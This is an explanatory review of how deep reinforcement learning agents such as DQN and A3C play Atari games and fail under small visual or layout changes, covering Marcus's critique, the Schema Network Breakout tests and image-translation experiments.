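# Brittleness of deep reinforcement learning in games: reliance on surface patterns and sensitivity to small visual changes

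## How agents learn games from pixels, and how brittleness is measured

Deep reinforcement learning (deep RL) trains a neural network by trial and error to choose the actions that earn the most reward. Researchers call the trained system an agent, and the network is its policy, the rule that turns what the agent observes into an action. These agents play many video games at or above human level, yet they often fail when a game's picture or layout changes in ways a person would barely notice, a weakness researchers call brittleness. In 2018 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus took it as evidence that the agents had never learned concepts such as wall or paddle, and much other work bears on whether he was right.

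Most of the evidence comes from games for the Atari 2600, a home console released in 1977. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) presented software that lets a program play these games through a common interface. The program receives the screen as an image 160 pixels wide and 210 high, in up to 128 colours, and sends back one of 18 joystick actions. The reward at each step is usually the change in score since the last frame. The games suit research because they vary widely, people find them hard, and their makers had no stake in any theory of AI.

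Breakout is the most important game here. The player slides a paddle left and right along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball up toward a wall of bricks near the top. The player scores points for every brick the ball knocks out and loses a life when the ball gets past the paddle.

### One decision in Breakout

The deep Q-network (DQN), introduced in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013), learned Atari games from the screen image alone. The DeepMind team published a larger version in *Nature* in 2015, and "DQN" in later work usually refers to this version. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) gives its dimensions, which are enough to follow a single move.

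The program first converts the colour screen to greyscale and shrinks it to 84×84 pixels. A single frame cannot show whether the ball is rising or falling, so the program stacks the last four processed frames. The network's whole input is 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 brightness values.

The input then passes through three convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image and record how strongly each filter matches at each place. The first layer has 32 filters of 8×8 pixels, which move four pixels at a time, and turns the input into 32 maps of 20×20 values. The second (64 filters, 4×4) and third (64 filters, 3×3) turn these into 64 maps of 7×7. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, describes such networks as shift-invariant feature recognizers, because they apply the same filters to every part of the screen. But that is true only of the filters. The next layer has 512 units, each with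 a separate weight for every cell of every 7×7 map, so what it learns about one spot on the screen does not automatically carry over to the spot beside it.

The last layer has one output per action, and Breakout has four actions: do nothing, launch the ball, move left and move right. Suppose the ball is falling to the left of the paddle and the outputs are 3.1, 3.0, 3.6 and 2.2 (invented numbers). The output for "move left" is the highest, so the agent moves left. The program holds that action for four frames and then repeats the calculation, which happens about fifteen times per second of play. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another recent textbook, still teaches the same stack of layers and rule of picking the largest output.

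### What the reward trains

Each output is an estimate of future reward. Q(s, a), the "Q" in the name, stands for the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and plays as well as possible from then on. The network begins with random weights, so its first estimates are worthless. Training improves them by comparing each estimate with what came next. If the agent took action a in situation s, received reward r and arrived in situation s′, the training procedure nudges Q(s, a) towards

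r + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action a′ now open to the agent. The discount factor γ is 0.99 in DQN. A point that lies a hundred decisions ahead, or about seven seconds of play, therefore counts for 0.37 of a point now. Over millions of moves the rule passes credit backwards, from the broken brick to the bounce that sent the ball there and to the paddle movement before the bounce.

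Two additions keep this process stable. The first, experience replay, stores the last million moves and trains the network on small random samples of them, because successive frames are too similar to make good training data. The second is a copy of the network, refreshed every 10,000 steps, that supplies the target values so that they do not shift with every update. The agent also makes some moves at random to find out what they lead to. All of its moves are random at the start of training, and one in ten are later on. A full run lasts 200 million frames, about 38 days of continuous play.

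During training, the DeepMind team also replaced every gain in score with +1 and every loss with −1, so that one setting would work for all games. In Breakout, for example, bricks in the higher rows are worth more points, but the agent receives +1 for breaking any brick.

So the network receives pixels, this simplified change in score, a signal that the game has ended, and the set of possible actions. No one labels the ball, the paddle or the wall in any picture. Telling them apart helps the network only if it raises the score, and if another feature of the image predicts the right move just as reliably, the training rule does not favor the ball over that feature. Some earlier Atari agents did get information about objects. DISCO, one of the methods in the 2012 benchmark, separated objects from the background, sorted them into classes and gave the learner their positions and velocities. It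 did particularly poorly compared with methods that used cruder inputs, so in 2015 there was little practical reason to return to object information.

Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), in *From Pixels to Actions*, reported that DQN learned to dig a tunnel through one end of the wall in Breakout, so that the ball bounced around behind the bricks and knocked them out from the back. Training rewarded these moves because they score well, which doesn't establish whether anything in the network corresponds to the words "wall" and "tunnel" that people naturally use to describe them.

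Three later algorithms recur in the experiments on brittleness. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Badia and colleagues, 2016) introduced A3C, which trains the policy directly. Its network outputs a probability for each action and an estimate of how much reward is still to come. Training makes a move more likely if it turns out better than that estimate and less likely if it turns out worse. Many copies of the game run in parallel, and the variety among them replaces DQN's stored moves.

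*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, which also adjusts action probabilities but uses each batch of play for several rounds of updates. Repeated updates on the same data can change a policy far too much, so PPO stops rewarding a change once an action's probability has moved by a set fraction, commonly 20 per cent, from its value at the start of the batch. For example, if an action with a probability of 0.50 turned out well, PPO gives no further reward for raising that probability above 0.60 until the next batch.

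*IMPALA* (Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues, 2018) scales up training by having many copies of the agent play at once and send their experience to a central learner. The copies' policies always lag slightly behind the learner's, so a correction called V-trace reweights their experience. The team trained a single network on all 57 Atari games in the collection and tried both a small network and one with 15 convolutional layers.

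DQN, A3C, PPO and IMPALA differ in how they use the score to update their weights. In their usual Atari form, all four are pixel agents, which receive only the screen image as input, with no separate information about what it contains.

### Training and testing in the same game

Machine-learning researchers normally test a system on data it did not train on. Bellemare and colleagues did something similar with their methods, tuning them on five games and then trying them on fifty others. But they tested each trained agent on the same game it had learned, with the same rules and picture. The agent played 5,000 episodes (complete plays of the game) to learn and then 500 more for its score. Most later work also tested agents under their training conditions. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, object that this masks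 reliance on shortcuts, meaning cues that accompany the right action during training but are not what makes it right. Such cues still work when the test is identical to training.

An Atari game always starts in the same state and responds in the same way to the same actions, so a program can score well by repeating a memorised sequence and ignoring the screen. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) tested whether DQN was doing this by comparing it with the Brute, a program that searches for good sequences and replays the best one it has found. They made the controls "sticky", so that at each step the console had a 25 per cent chance of repeating the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. In Space Invaders the Brute's average score fell from 1,432 to 148, while DQN's went from 673 to 687. In Asterix the Brute's fell from 6,909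 to 308 and DQN's from 3,501 to 3,123. In the five games they tested, DQN was responding to the screen rather than replaying a memorised sequence, so its brittleness needs another explanation. Sticky controls, now a common setting, don't reveal that brittleness because they leave the picture and the rules unchanged.

### Return, generalization gap and human-normalized score

The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode. Agents usually train on the discounted sum, while Atari results report the plain sum, which is simply the final score. Write J for a policy's average return under some set of conditions. Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2026), in *KAGE-Bench*, define the generalization gap as the return under training conditions minus the return under changed ones:

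J_train − J_test.

The test is normally zero-shot, meaning the agent plays the changed game with no further training. If an agent averages 400 points in ordinary Breakout and 40 in an altered version, its gap is 360 points.

A gap can mislead on its own, because an agent that performs very badly in both versions has a gap near zero. The return also combines partial progress and success in one number, so an agent that nearly finishes and one that gets stuck early may look more similar than they are. For these reasons, Cherepanov and colleagues also record how far their agents travel and whether they complete the task.

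Points are worth different amounts in different games, and comparisons across games need a common scale. The usual one is the human-normalized score:

(agent − random) / (human − random).

On the human-normalised scale, random play scores 0 and the reference human scores 1, or 100 per cent. In the 2015 DQN results for Breakout, which van Hasselt and colleagues reprint, random play scored 1.7 points, a professional games tester 31.8 and DQN 401.2. DQN beat random play by 399.5 points, and the tester did so by 30.1. Dividing 399.5 by 30.1 gives DQN a normalised score of 13.27, or about 1,327 per cent.

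DQN's score in Breakout is high because it is divided by the human tester's margin over random play, which was small, so it doesn't mean that DQN was thirteen times as good as a person in general. In Boxing, the tester beat random play by only 4.2 points, and DQN's score was 1,708 per cent. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game of ladders and keys with very rare rewards, DQN scored nothing. A few very high scores pull up the average, so DQN's mean over 49 games was 241 per cent while its median was 93.5 per cent. The scores also depend on which human is the baseline, since the 2012 benchmark used a beginner and later studies used professionals.

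The scale can also hide large losses, which is a more serious problem for studying brittleness. An agent whose Breakout score fell from 401.2 to 31.8 after a change to the game would lose 92 per cent of its points but still rank as exactly human-level. The loss relative to the agent's own earlier score is therefore often more informative.

In an early test away from the usual starting point, Van Hasselt and colleagues began episodes from 100 positions taken from a human expert's games. DQN's published median on this test was 47.5 per cent, about half its usual figure. Episodes ran for up to 30 minutes instead of 5, so the new positions may not account for the whole difference.

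Blüml and colleagues note that deep RL agents developed after DQN reached superhuman scores on all the games in the standard Atari set. An agent that fails a changed game today may therefore have been far better than DQN at the original.

### Three kinds of change

An appearance-only change alters the picture and leaves the game's rules, movements and rewards as they were. New colours for Breakout's bricks would be an example. Cherepanov and colleagues make the definition exact by separating the true state of the game, s (where everything is and how it is moving), from the image o that the program draws from it. Only the drawing step may change. A pixel agent acts on o, so its behaviour in a given state depends on its policy and on the drawing step together:

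π_ξ(a | s) = Σ π(a | o) · O_ξ(o | s), summed over the possible images o.

Here π(a | o) is the probability that the agent takes action a on receiving image o, and O_ξ(o | s) is the probability that the game draws image o for state s under visual settings ξ. Changing ξ changes only the agent's behaviour in each state. For a policy that reacts only to its current input, the generalization gap is therefore exactly the difference between two ways of playing the same game. The right moves stay the same, which makes this the cleanest test of what in the image the agent depends on. However, the definition allows unfair images, such as one where the ball is the same colour as its background and a person would fail too.

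A rule or layout change alters how the game behaves or where its objects are, as with a faster ball or a different maze. The best move may change, so the agent has to adapt its play as well as recognise the scene. This makes a drop in score harder to interpret, because the game may simply have become more difficult. Blüml and colleagues therefore built HackAtari, their collection of altered Atari games, mainly from simplifications. One stops all the cars in the road-crossing game Freeway, which should leave a person's score the same or higher. Some changes that look cosmetic also count as rule or layout changes. For example, a paddle placed a few pixels higher meets the ball sooner, which changes the timing of every return.

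An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the input, computed to make the network act wrongly. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) use the network's gradients to find whether brightening or darkening each pixel would do more to undermine the action the network currently ranks highest. The basic version of the method shifts every pixel by the same tiny amount in the harmful direction. The game itself doesn't change, and a person may be unable to tell the altered image from the original. Random noise of the same size would be very unlikely to produce this pattern. The test therefore measures a worst case, which is how little an ordinary screen has to change before the network gets it wrong. It doesn't estimate how often the agent would fail if the bricks were simply repainted.

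## Gary Marcus's argument and the Breakout experiment behind it

In *Deep Learning*, Marcus (2018) lists ten problems with the neural networks behind recent progress in AI, including a few paragraphs criticizing game-playing agents. He points out that "deep" refers to the number of layers in a network, not to abstract understanding, and that a network may be unable to learn even everyday concepts such as "ball" or "opponent".

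His main example is the tunnel that DQN learned to dig in Breakout. A widely circulated video of the agent came with the explanation that after 240 minutes of training it "realizes" that tunnelling through the wall is the best way to win. Marcus answers that the agent doesn't understand what a tunnel or a wall is, and that it has learned only "specific contingencies for particular scenarios". His reasoning goes roughly as follows:

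1. An agent that has learned a concept such as wall or paddle can still use it when the game changes in a minor way.
2. A3C, a more efficient successor to DQN, failed at Breakout when researchers moved the paddle to a different height or put a wall in the middle of the screen.
3. So A3C had not learned these concepts. It had learned behaviour that resembles using them, within a narrow range of heavily practised situations.
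4. DQN learns in a similar way, so the same holds for DQN and for deep RL generally.
5. It is therefore misleading to credit such agents with concepts like wall or paddle.

Marcus calls the mistake overattribution. He borrows the term from comparative psychology, where it means crediting an animal with more understanding than its behaviour shows.

Marcus assumes, without arguing for it, that a concept must survive minor changes when he asks for a concept of wall "that was robust". Whether failure in a changed game shows that a concept is missing is a separate question. He also moves between two conclusions of different strength. To conclude that the word "realizes" goes beyond the evidence, he needs only reasonable doubt about what the agent learned. But he also writes that the agent "has learned no such thing", which requires some positive reason to think the concept is absent.

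The experiment also tested a different agent from the one in the video, A3C instead of DQN, and it didn't look at tunnelling. The wall in the experiment is a solid barrier that the ball can't break, whereas the wall in the video is made of bricks.

Marcus also says that his own team at Geometric Intelligence, a startup that Uber later bought, found "similar results" in a slalom game, but he gives no scores or description of the test, so readers can't evaluate the claim. He cites Huang and colleagues, who used adversarial perturbations to make DQN, A3C and related game-playing agents fail.

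### Why Marcus expected the failures

An older argument about neural networks underlies these examples. In 1997 Marcus trained small networks on a very simple rule, f(x) = x, so the right output for 12 is 12. He wrote the numbers in binary and trained the networks only on even ones. The networks gave correct answers for some even numbers they had never seen, but they failed on all the odd ones. Given 15, for example, a network would answer 14.

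In binary, 15 is 1111 and 14 is 1110, so the error is in the last digit. Every even number ends in 0, so the networks had never needed to produce a 1 there during training. A person who understood the rule would copy the digit. The networks had learned something that matched the rule on the training examples but not elsewhere. Marcus concludes that such networks can handle cases between their training examples but can't go beyond the space those examples cover, and he regards the poor transfer of modern networks as an extension of the same problem.

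Marcus allows one exception, writing that convolution guarantees a network can handle an object that has merely shifted to another place. This makes the raised paddle an awkward example for him, since the paddle has only moved up a few pixels. But in the usual Atari network, the guarantee covers only the convolutional filters. If the experiment is sound, the network is vulnerable even to a kind of change that Marcus thought convolution could handle.

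### Vicarious's version of Breakout

The experiment comes from *Schema Networks* (Kansky, Silver and colleagues, 2017). The researchers worked at Vicarious, a Californian AI company, and mainly wanted to present the Schema Network as a rival to deep RL. They chose A3C as their main comparison because it was the best of its family of methods.

They wrote their own version of Breakout, which they could alter freely. Its scoring differs from Atari's. According to the notes to the game code, Vicarious' *Breakout Environments from Schema Network ICML '17 Paper*, the player loses points whenever the ball gets past the paddle, so an agent that keeps missing can finish below zero.

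Kansky and colleagues tested agents zero-shot on four variations of this game:

- **Offset paddle.** The paddle sits a few pixels higher.
- **Middle wall.** A solid wall stands in the middle of the screen, and the player has to aim around it to reach the bricks.
- **Random target.** When the ball hits any brick in a group, the whole group disappears and comes back at a random position, so the player has to keep taking new aim.
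- **Juggling.** There are three balls and no bricks. The best possible score is zero, which the player gets by never dropping a ball.

All of these change the layout, not just the appearance, and keep the way objects move and collide. A fifth test, with bricks that reduce the score, required separate training.

### How a Schema Network learns and plans

A3C learns which action to take in response to an image, while a Schema Network learns to predict what will happen next and works out its actions from the predictions. Its input comes from a separate program that converts each frame into a list of entities, which in this experiment are the single pixels that make up the objects. Each entity has a position and 53 yes-or-no attributes that identify the part it belongs to: 21 for parts of bricks, 30 for parts of the paddle, one for walls and one for the ball. The Schema Network is therefore an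 object-centric agent, meaning one that receives objects and their properties instead of raw pixels.

A schema is a small rule of cause and effect. If certain attributes hold now, and perhaps if the player takes a certain action, then some attribute will hold at the next step. One schema might be that the paddle moves left if the player presses "left" and the space to its left is empty. All the conditions have to hold before the rule applies:

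φ = α₁ AND α₂ AND … AND a,

where the α's are attributes of an entity and its neighbours, a is an optional action, and φ is 1 when the rule applies. Several rules can lead to the same result. A ball may change direction because it met a brick or because it met the paddle, so the program joins the rules with OR. It also adds a default for positions, under which an object stays where it is unless some rule moves it.

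The Schema Network's rules describe positions relative to one another ("the cell to the left"), and it applies the same rules everywhere on the screen. A rule about the ball hitting the paddle therefore works just as well after the paddle moves up. The network has to learn what happens in a collision, but its designers built in the assumption that collisions work the same way everywhere.

To learn the rules, the program collects examples from play. Each one pairs an entity's surroundings at one moment (a row of X) with the value of some attribute at the next (an entry of y). It then looks for a set of rules W that makes this quantity small:

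(1/D) · |y − f_W(X)| + C · |W|.

The first part is the share of the D examples that the rules predict wrongly. The second counts the conditions in all the rules, and the constant C sets how heavily complexity counts against accuracy. Finding the best W would take too long, so the program adds one rule at a time. It picks an event that the current rules don't predict and finds a rule that covers this event and as many others as possible without any false alarms. Then it removes every condition the rule doesn't need. Suppose its first attempt is "the ball bounces up if it touches the paddle and there is a brick in the next column". If the ball also bounces without the brick, the program removes the brick condition. It then moves on to events the rules still don't predict.

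To plan, the program first runs the rules forward over a limited number of future steps to find rewards that may be within reach. It picks the earliest one and works backwards, identifying which rule could produce it, what conditions that rule needs one step before, and which rules could produce those conditions, until it reaches actions available now. For example, a point at step 20 may require the ball to be beside a brick at step 19, which requires the paddle to be under the ball at step 7, which requires three presses of "left" before then. If the chain runs into a contradiction, the program tries another, and if none works, it moves on to the next reward. It also looks for actions that avoid as many penalties as possible while still reaching the chosen reward. It then carries out the plan and repeats the process.

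The method suits the variations well because the rules stay true when a wall appears or the paddle moves, and the program makes a new plan from them.

### The scores

A3C trained on 200,000 frames of the standard game. The Schema Network trained on 100,000 frames of a smaller version, Mini Breakout, so even the standard game was new to it. Kansky and colleagues also ran A3C with 34 extra input layers, four marking which kind of object each pixel belongs to and 30 marking the parts of the paddle. The table gives the average score per episode ± the standard deviation. The last row comes from the separately trained agents.

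| Version of Breakout | A3C, image only | A3C, image and object information | Schema Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | not given | not given | 36.33 ± 6.17 |
| Offset paddle | 0.60 ± 20.05 | 11.10 ± 17.44 | 41.42 ± 6.29 |
| Middle wall | 9.55 ± 17.44 | 8.00 ± 14.61 | 35.22 ± 12.23 |
| Random target | 6.83 ± 5.02 | 6.88 ± 6.19 | 21.38 ± 5.02 |
| Juggling | −39.35 ± 14.57 | −17.52 ± 17.39 | −0.11 ± 0.34 |
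| Half negative bricks | −3.80 ± 7.55 | 1.55 ± 6.41 | 5.77 ± 4.30 |

The Schema Network did about as well with a raised paddle or a middle wall as in the standard game, and it juggled almost perfectly. A3C did far worse in every variation. Object information helped A3C somewhat with the raised paddle and with juggling but made no real difference to the other two zero-shot variations.

Kansky and colleagues also gave agents a chance to adapt. They compared the Schema Network with Progressive Networks, an extension of A3C that freezes the trained network and connects a fresh copy to it for each new game. After 100,000 frames of ordinary Breakout, both played 45,000 frames with the middle wall. The Progressive Networks needed much of this extra training to improve, whereas the Schema Network played well from the start without learning anything new.

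The test with negative bricks most directly examines what an agent has learned about the cause of reward. During training, six colours of brick were worth +1 and two were worth −1. The bad bricks made up a third of the total and were scattered at random. In the test, all the good bricks were on one half of the wall and all the bad ones on the other. An agent that had connected colour with reward should aim for the good half. Kansky and colleagues concluded that the Schema Network aimed for the good half and that A3C favoured neither.

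That result looks fragile, however. In a review draft of *Schema Networks* (2017) on the company's website, A3C with the image alone scored 5.95 on this test, almost level with the Schema Network's 6.34, and A3C with object information scored −1.75. In the published version, A3C scored −3.80 with the image alone and 1.55 with object information. The Schema Network's training changed between the versions, from 100,000 frames of a mini game to 200,000 frames of the full one, but the training listed for A3C stayed the same. Because the image-only score differs by almost ten points between two reports of the same test, it is weak evidence about whether A3C learned what the colours meant.

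### How much the experiment can carry

The most serious omission for Marcus's argument is A3C's score on the unchanged game. Kansky and colleagues leave it out because A3C trained on that game, so the score wouldn't be zero-shot. Without it, readers can't calculate the generalization gap. An agent that scores 0.60 with a raised paddle may have lost nearly everything it had learned, or it may never have played well. Kansky and colleagues also report no score for random play in Breakout, so readers can't tell how much skill A3C retained.

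The short training adds to this worry, since DQN's standard run on Atari was a thousand times as long. A simplified game probably takes less practice, but Kansky and colleagues note that A3C did not learn as reliably as the Schema Network in Mini Breakout. However, Vicarious' *General Game Playing With Schema Networks* (2017), a company post about the work, says the A3C agent reached "expert scores" on the original game. If it did, the drop was real and large. But the post gives no number, and a later Breakout test by Gamrian and Goldberg is stronger evidence.

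The post does include a random-play baseline for a different game, a version of Space Invaders that Vicarious built. A3C averaged 44.2 points out of a possible 50, and random play averaged −8.65. When Vicarious raised the bunkers that shelter the player by 3 per cent, A3C's average fell to 34.5, while the Schema Network's fell only from 46.5 to 45.4. A3C lost about a fifth of its points but kept 83 per cent of its original margin over random play, whereas the Breakout scores suggest a collapse. In a version with a single alien, however, A3C did no better than chance, scoring 6.94 against 7.45 for random play.

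With the raised paddle, A3C's scores averaged 0.60 with a standard deviation of 20.05. Kansky and colleagues averaged only the best two of five A3C training runs, and they don't state whether the standard deviation is across episodes or across runs. If it is across episodes and the scores roughly follow a bell curve, about one episode in six ended above 20, more than half of the Schema Network's average in the standard game. Or perhaps one of the two agents coped with the new paddle and the other didn't. Either possibility would weaken the claim that A3C simply failed. Choosing the best two runs favours A3C, so it doesn't explain why the Schema Network scored higher, but it hides how often training produced an agent that transferred well or badly.

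Some of the variations are also poor tests of Marcus's conclusion, regardless of the scores. A middle wall blocks shots that used to work, so an agent could recognise the wall and still lose because it had never practised aiming around one. Random target and juggling also require new skills. Kansky and colleagues themselves write that the failures come as "no surprise", because the policy that A3C learned no longer applies. The raised paddle is a better test. The player still has to get under the ball, a little earlier than before, and an agent that had learned what a paddle does should need very little adjustment. Marcus's argument therefore depends mostly on this one variation, which also has the largest spread. Kansky and colleagues assert that people have no trouble with any of these changes, but their tables contain no human scores.

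The Schema Network received ready-made objects from what borea17, a blogger who worked through the method in detail, calls a handcrafted image parser. The parser needs every possible attribute defined in advance. With a single attribute for walls, it presumably labelled the new barrier in the middle of the screen as a wall before the network received it. This head start is a good reason not to treat the scores as a fair comparison between two ways of learning from pixels. It matters much less for Marcus's claim, which is about A3C and doesn't depend on the Schema Network.

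The A3C runs with object information partly test how much the head start mattered, and Vicarious described the results in two ways. Kansky and colleagues suggest in their paper that such input can improve how deep RL agents generalise, while the company's post calls the improvement minor. Each description fits some of the numbers. With a raised paddle, the average score rose by about ten points, still some 30 short of the Schema Network's, and with a middle wall it fell slightly. So the lack of object labels can't fully explain A3C's trouble, at least after this amount of training.

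Marcus doesn't present the Schema Network as a replacement for deep RL either. He notes in a footnote that it handles several versions of Breakout but apparently lacks the "multi-game generality" of DeepMind's system, which learned dozens of games with the same settings. Vicarious did extend the method to Space Invaders and to Sokoban, a block-pushing puzzle. For Space Invaders, the team had to add rules for objects that appear and disappear, and it used a different planning method. The learning procedure also assumes that the same situation always leads to the same result, and Kansky and colleagues had not yet adapted it to games that involve chance.

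The Vicarious results are decent evidence that one A3C agent depended on details of the layout it had trained on. They support Marcus's modest conclusion, that the word "realizes" is too strong, better than his bold one. Extending the result to deep RL in general would require testing agents that have trained longer and whose scores on the original game are known, using changes that don't affect which moves are correct.

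### The 2018 exchange

Replies to Marcus came within days and mostly concerned deep learning as a whole. Synced's *Gary Marcus’ Deep Learning Critique Triggers Backlash* (2018) reports that Thomas Dietterich, a leading machine-learning researcher, posted ten tweets against the article. Dietterich objected that deep learning "learns representations as well as mappings". A translation network reads a sentence, stores a representation of it and generates the translation from that representation, and it works better than anything the older symbolic approach produced. He described deep learning as a new style of programming whose reusable parts researchers were still working out. In a tweet reproduced in TNW's *That’s not how any of this works*, he complained that Marcus barely addressed the field's accomplishments and minimised others.

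Yann LeCun, then Facebook's director of AI research, wrote that Dietterich was "exactly right". He suggested that Marcus had confused deep learning with supervised learning, in which people provide the correct answer for each training example, and said the article made "exactly zero" valuable recommendations. In a later interview titled *AI critic Gary Marcus*, Marcus recalled that LeCun had also called the article "mostly wrong" and had never explained which parts were wrong.

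LeCun's point about supervised learning does little to weaken the Breakout argument, because A3C learns from rewards and isn't given the correct moves. Dietterich's point about representations is stronger. A network might represent the paddle well and still play badly when the paddle's height changes, if the layers that choose the action can use that representation only at the old height. Marcus had already granted in his article that networks form internal units for lines and for more complex parts of a picture, but he denied that these amount to a concept. Scores alone can't settle that disagreement, since they measure only how well the agent played. In the tweets that Synced quotes, neither Dietterich nor LeCun disputes the Breakout results.

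The argument resumed in November 2018, and Marcus answered both men the following month in an essay for the magazine Nautilus, *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols* (2018). He wrote that LeCun had accused him of hating deep learning and had told him he had no right to criticise it because he didn't develop algorithms. Marcus replied that science needs critics, that he had used deep learning at his own company, and that his article had explicitly advised against abandoning it. He wanted to combine it with symbol manipulation, in which a program applies explicit rules to variables, as in algebra. A rule such as f(x) = x then holds for both odd and even numbers, regardless of which the program has encountered before.

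Dietterich had argued that nobody knew how far deep learning could go. Marcus conceded that no one had proved a formal limit, but he thought that weak reasoning, poor language comprehension and adversarial examples were strong evidence of one. He closed with a new experiment by Michael Alcorn, Anh Nguyen and others, in which an image classifier mistook an overturned school bus for a snowplow. Marcus took the error to mean that the network couldn't distinguish features that often accompany snowplows, such as snow on the road, from features that make something a snowplow.

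## Tests that change only how the game looks

The Vicarious experiment left two doubts about Marcus's argument. It gave no score for its A3C agent in the ordinary game, and the new layouts may simply have been harder to play. Another experiment with A3C and Breakout avoids both problems. Gamrian and Goldberg (2019), in *Transfer Learning for Related Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Image-to-Image Translation*, trained an agent on the Atari game until it scored 300 points, which took 43 million frames. They then added decorations to the screen that had no effect on the ball, the paddle or the score, and tested the agent zero-shot on four versions:

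- **Constant rectangle.** A rectangle the size of a brick sits at a fixed place in the background.
- **Moving square.** A square changes its place every 1,000 steps, moving among three fixed positions.
- **Green lines.** Green lines of different sizes run across the background.
- **Diagonals.** Diagonal lines cover the left side of the background.

The agent scored 302 in the ordinary game, but 3 with the rectangle, 0 with the moving square, 2 with the green lines and 0 with the diagonals. The last four scores are about the level of random play. Each score comes from a single test game, but the drops are far too large to be due to chance.

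Gamrian and Goldberg concluded that the network "does not necessarily learn the game's concepts" and relies heavily on the images it receives. They assumed, without testing any people, that the decorations wouldn't trouble a person. The assumption seems safe for the rectangle, since a player who expected the ball to bounce off it would learn within seconds that it doesn't. It is a little less safe for the green lines, which hide part of the ball in some frames.

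### Retraining on the altered game

The usual way to adapt a trained network is fine-tuning, which means continuing its training on the new task. Gamrian and Goldberg tried four forms of it on every altered version. In two, they retrained all the layers, either keeping the old output layer or replacing it with a new one. In the other two, they froze the first three convolutional layers and trained the rest, starting from either their old weights or random ones. After 60 million frames, none of the four beat a network trained from scratch, and some did worse. In the version with the rectangle, networks trained from scratch reliably passed 300 points, while the fine-tuned ones struggled to pass 200.

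Gamrian and Goldberg blame overfitting, meaning that the network's old weights were fitted so closely to the details of its training images that they hindered further learning. Lack of exploration may also have contributed. A trained A3C agent gives a high probability to the moves it learned to favor, so in the altered game it would keep making the same bad moves and rarely find better ones to learn from.

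Some agents recover quickly from a change in the game's appearance. *AXIOM* (2025) describes one that, unlike the A3C network, is built to learn what objects look like separately from how they move. When its developers recoloured every object and the background halfway through training, its score often dropped at first, apparently because it treated the recoloured objects as new ones. The agent then recovered quickly by linking them to the movements it had already learned.

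### Translating the picture back

Gamrian and Goldberg's most informative test kept the agent's weights fixed and changed its input. They trained a second network, G, to translate each frame t of the altered game into the matching frame of ordinary Breakout. The agent then chose its action from the translated frame, following π(a | G(t)) instead of π(a | t).

Training G would be easy with matching pairs of frames, one ordinary and one altered, showing the same moment of play. Gamrian and Goldberg assumed that such pairs wouldn't be available. They ran an untrained agent in both versions of the game and collected two separate piles of images. The method they used, an unaligned generative adversarial network (GAN), works from these piles in three steps:

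1. The network G takes an altered frame and produces an image meant to look like ordinary Breakout.
2. A further network, the discriminator, learns to tell G's images from real frames of ordinary Breakout. G's training rewards it for images that the discriminator can't tell apart from real ones.
3. Another translator, G₂, turns the result back into an altered frame, and training penalises any difference from the frame that went in. The goal is G₂(G(t)) = t.

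Without the last step, G could pass the discriminator's check by producing any realistic Breakout screen, even one with the ball in the wrong place. Translating the screen back requires G to preserve whatever distinguishes one frame from another, including the ball's position.

With translated frames, the same agent scored 362 with the rectangle, 300 with the moving square, 300 with the green lines and 338 with the diagonals. Training the translator took about 100,000 frames of each altered game, compared with the tens of millions needed to train a new agent.

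These scores are somewhat inflated because GAN training is unstable, and Gamrian and Goldberg let the agent play with many saved versions of G and kept the one that scored best. The agent received no further training, but the selection used scores from the altered game. The choice of translator also mattered a great deal. In a separate comparison on the rectangle version, the agent reached 399 points with UNIT, the GAN design they had chosen, and only 26 with CycleGAN, a rival design. The recovery is still real, because picking the best of many attempts can raise a score from 270 to 300 but not from 3 to 300.

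### Where the failure lies

The agent recovered as soon as the screen looked familiar again, which shows that its ability to track and return the ball was intact. The collapse therefore came from how the network responds to an unfamiliar picture, not from a fragile grasp of how to play.

The translated frames also had visible faults. G sometimes added, removed or smudged bricks, or left out the ball, but the agent still scored over 300. A likely reason is that missing bricks are normal in Breakout, where the player removes them throughout the game, whereas a rectangle floating in the empty area never appeared in training. The agent also had a memory layer, which may have helped it play through frames without a ball.

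These results count against the strongest reading of Marcus, that the agent had learned only responses to particular scenes, because what it had learned worked across thousands of different arrangements of ball, paddle and bricks. But the experiment supports his narrower point about robustness. A player who knows what matters in Breakout can ignore a drawing in the background, while this agent needed another network to remove the drawing first.

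Because the translation happens before the image enters the agent, it can't show which layers failed. The early layers may have failed to detect the ball among the decorations, or they may have represented it in a form that the later layers couldn't use. *Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching* (Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025) came closer to separating these possibilities by splitting each agent into two parts. The experiments used CarRacing, a driving game whose background can be green, red or blue. Each agent's convolutional layers formed the "encoder" and its remaining layers the "controller", and the team joined encoders to controllers from other agents.

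Joined directly, the halves barely worked, with average scores between −4 and 175. The team then gave both encoders matching images of the same moments in different colours and fitted a simple transformation between their outputs:

τ(x) = Rx + b,

where x is the list of numbers one encoder produces, R is a matrix and b is a constant shift. With this single step between the halves, the averages rose to between 786 and 859, about as good as agents trained in one piece. A controller that had only ever worked with a green background could drive on a red one, provided that its encoder had trained on red.

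So the layers that choose actions don't have to be relearned for each colour, which agrees with the recovery in Breakout. However, the direct joins failed even when both halves had trained on the same colour in separate runs. What the numbers inside each network represent depends on its random starting weights, so those low scores don't measure damage from the colour change. The experiment also replaces the encoder with one already trained on the new colour, so it doesn't test how the original encoder would have handled that colour. The results were much weaker in LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft, perhaps because a slight mismatch there is enough to cause a crash.

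### Road Fighter

Gamrian and Goldberg regarded their Breakout versions as toy examples and repeated the test on Road Fighter, a Nintendo racing game with four levels. The levels have the same rules but different scenery. An agent trained with A2C, a variant of A3C, scored over 10,000 points on the first level and 0 on each of the others.

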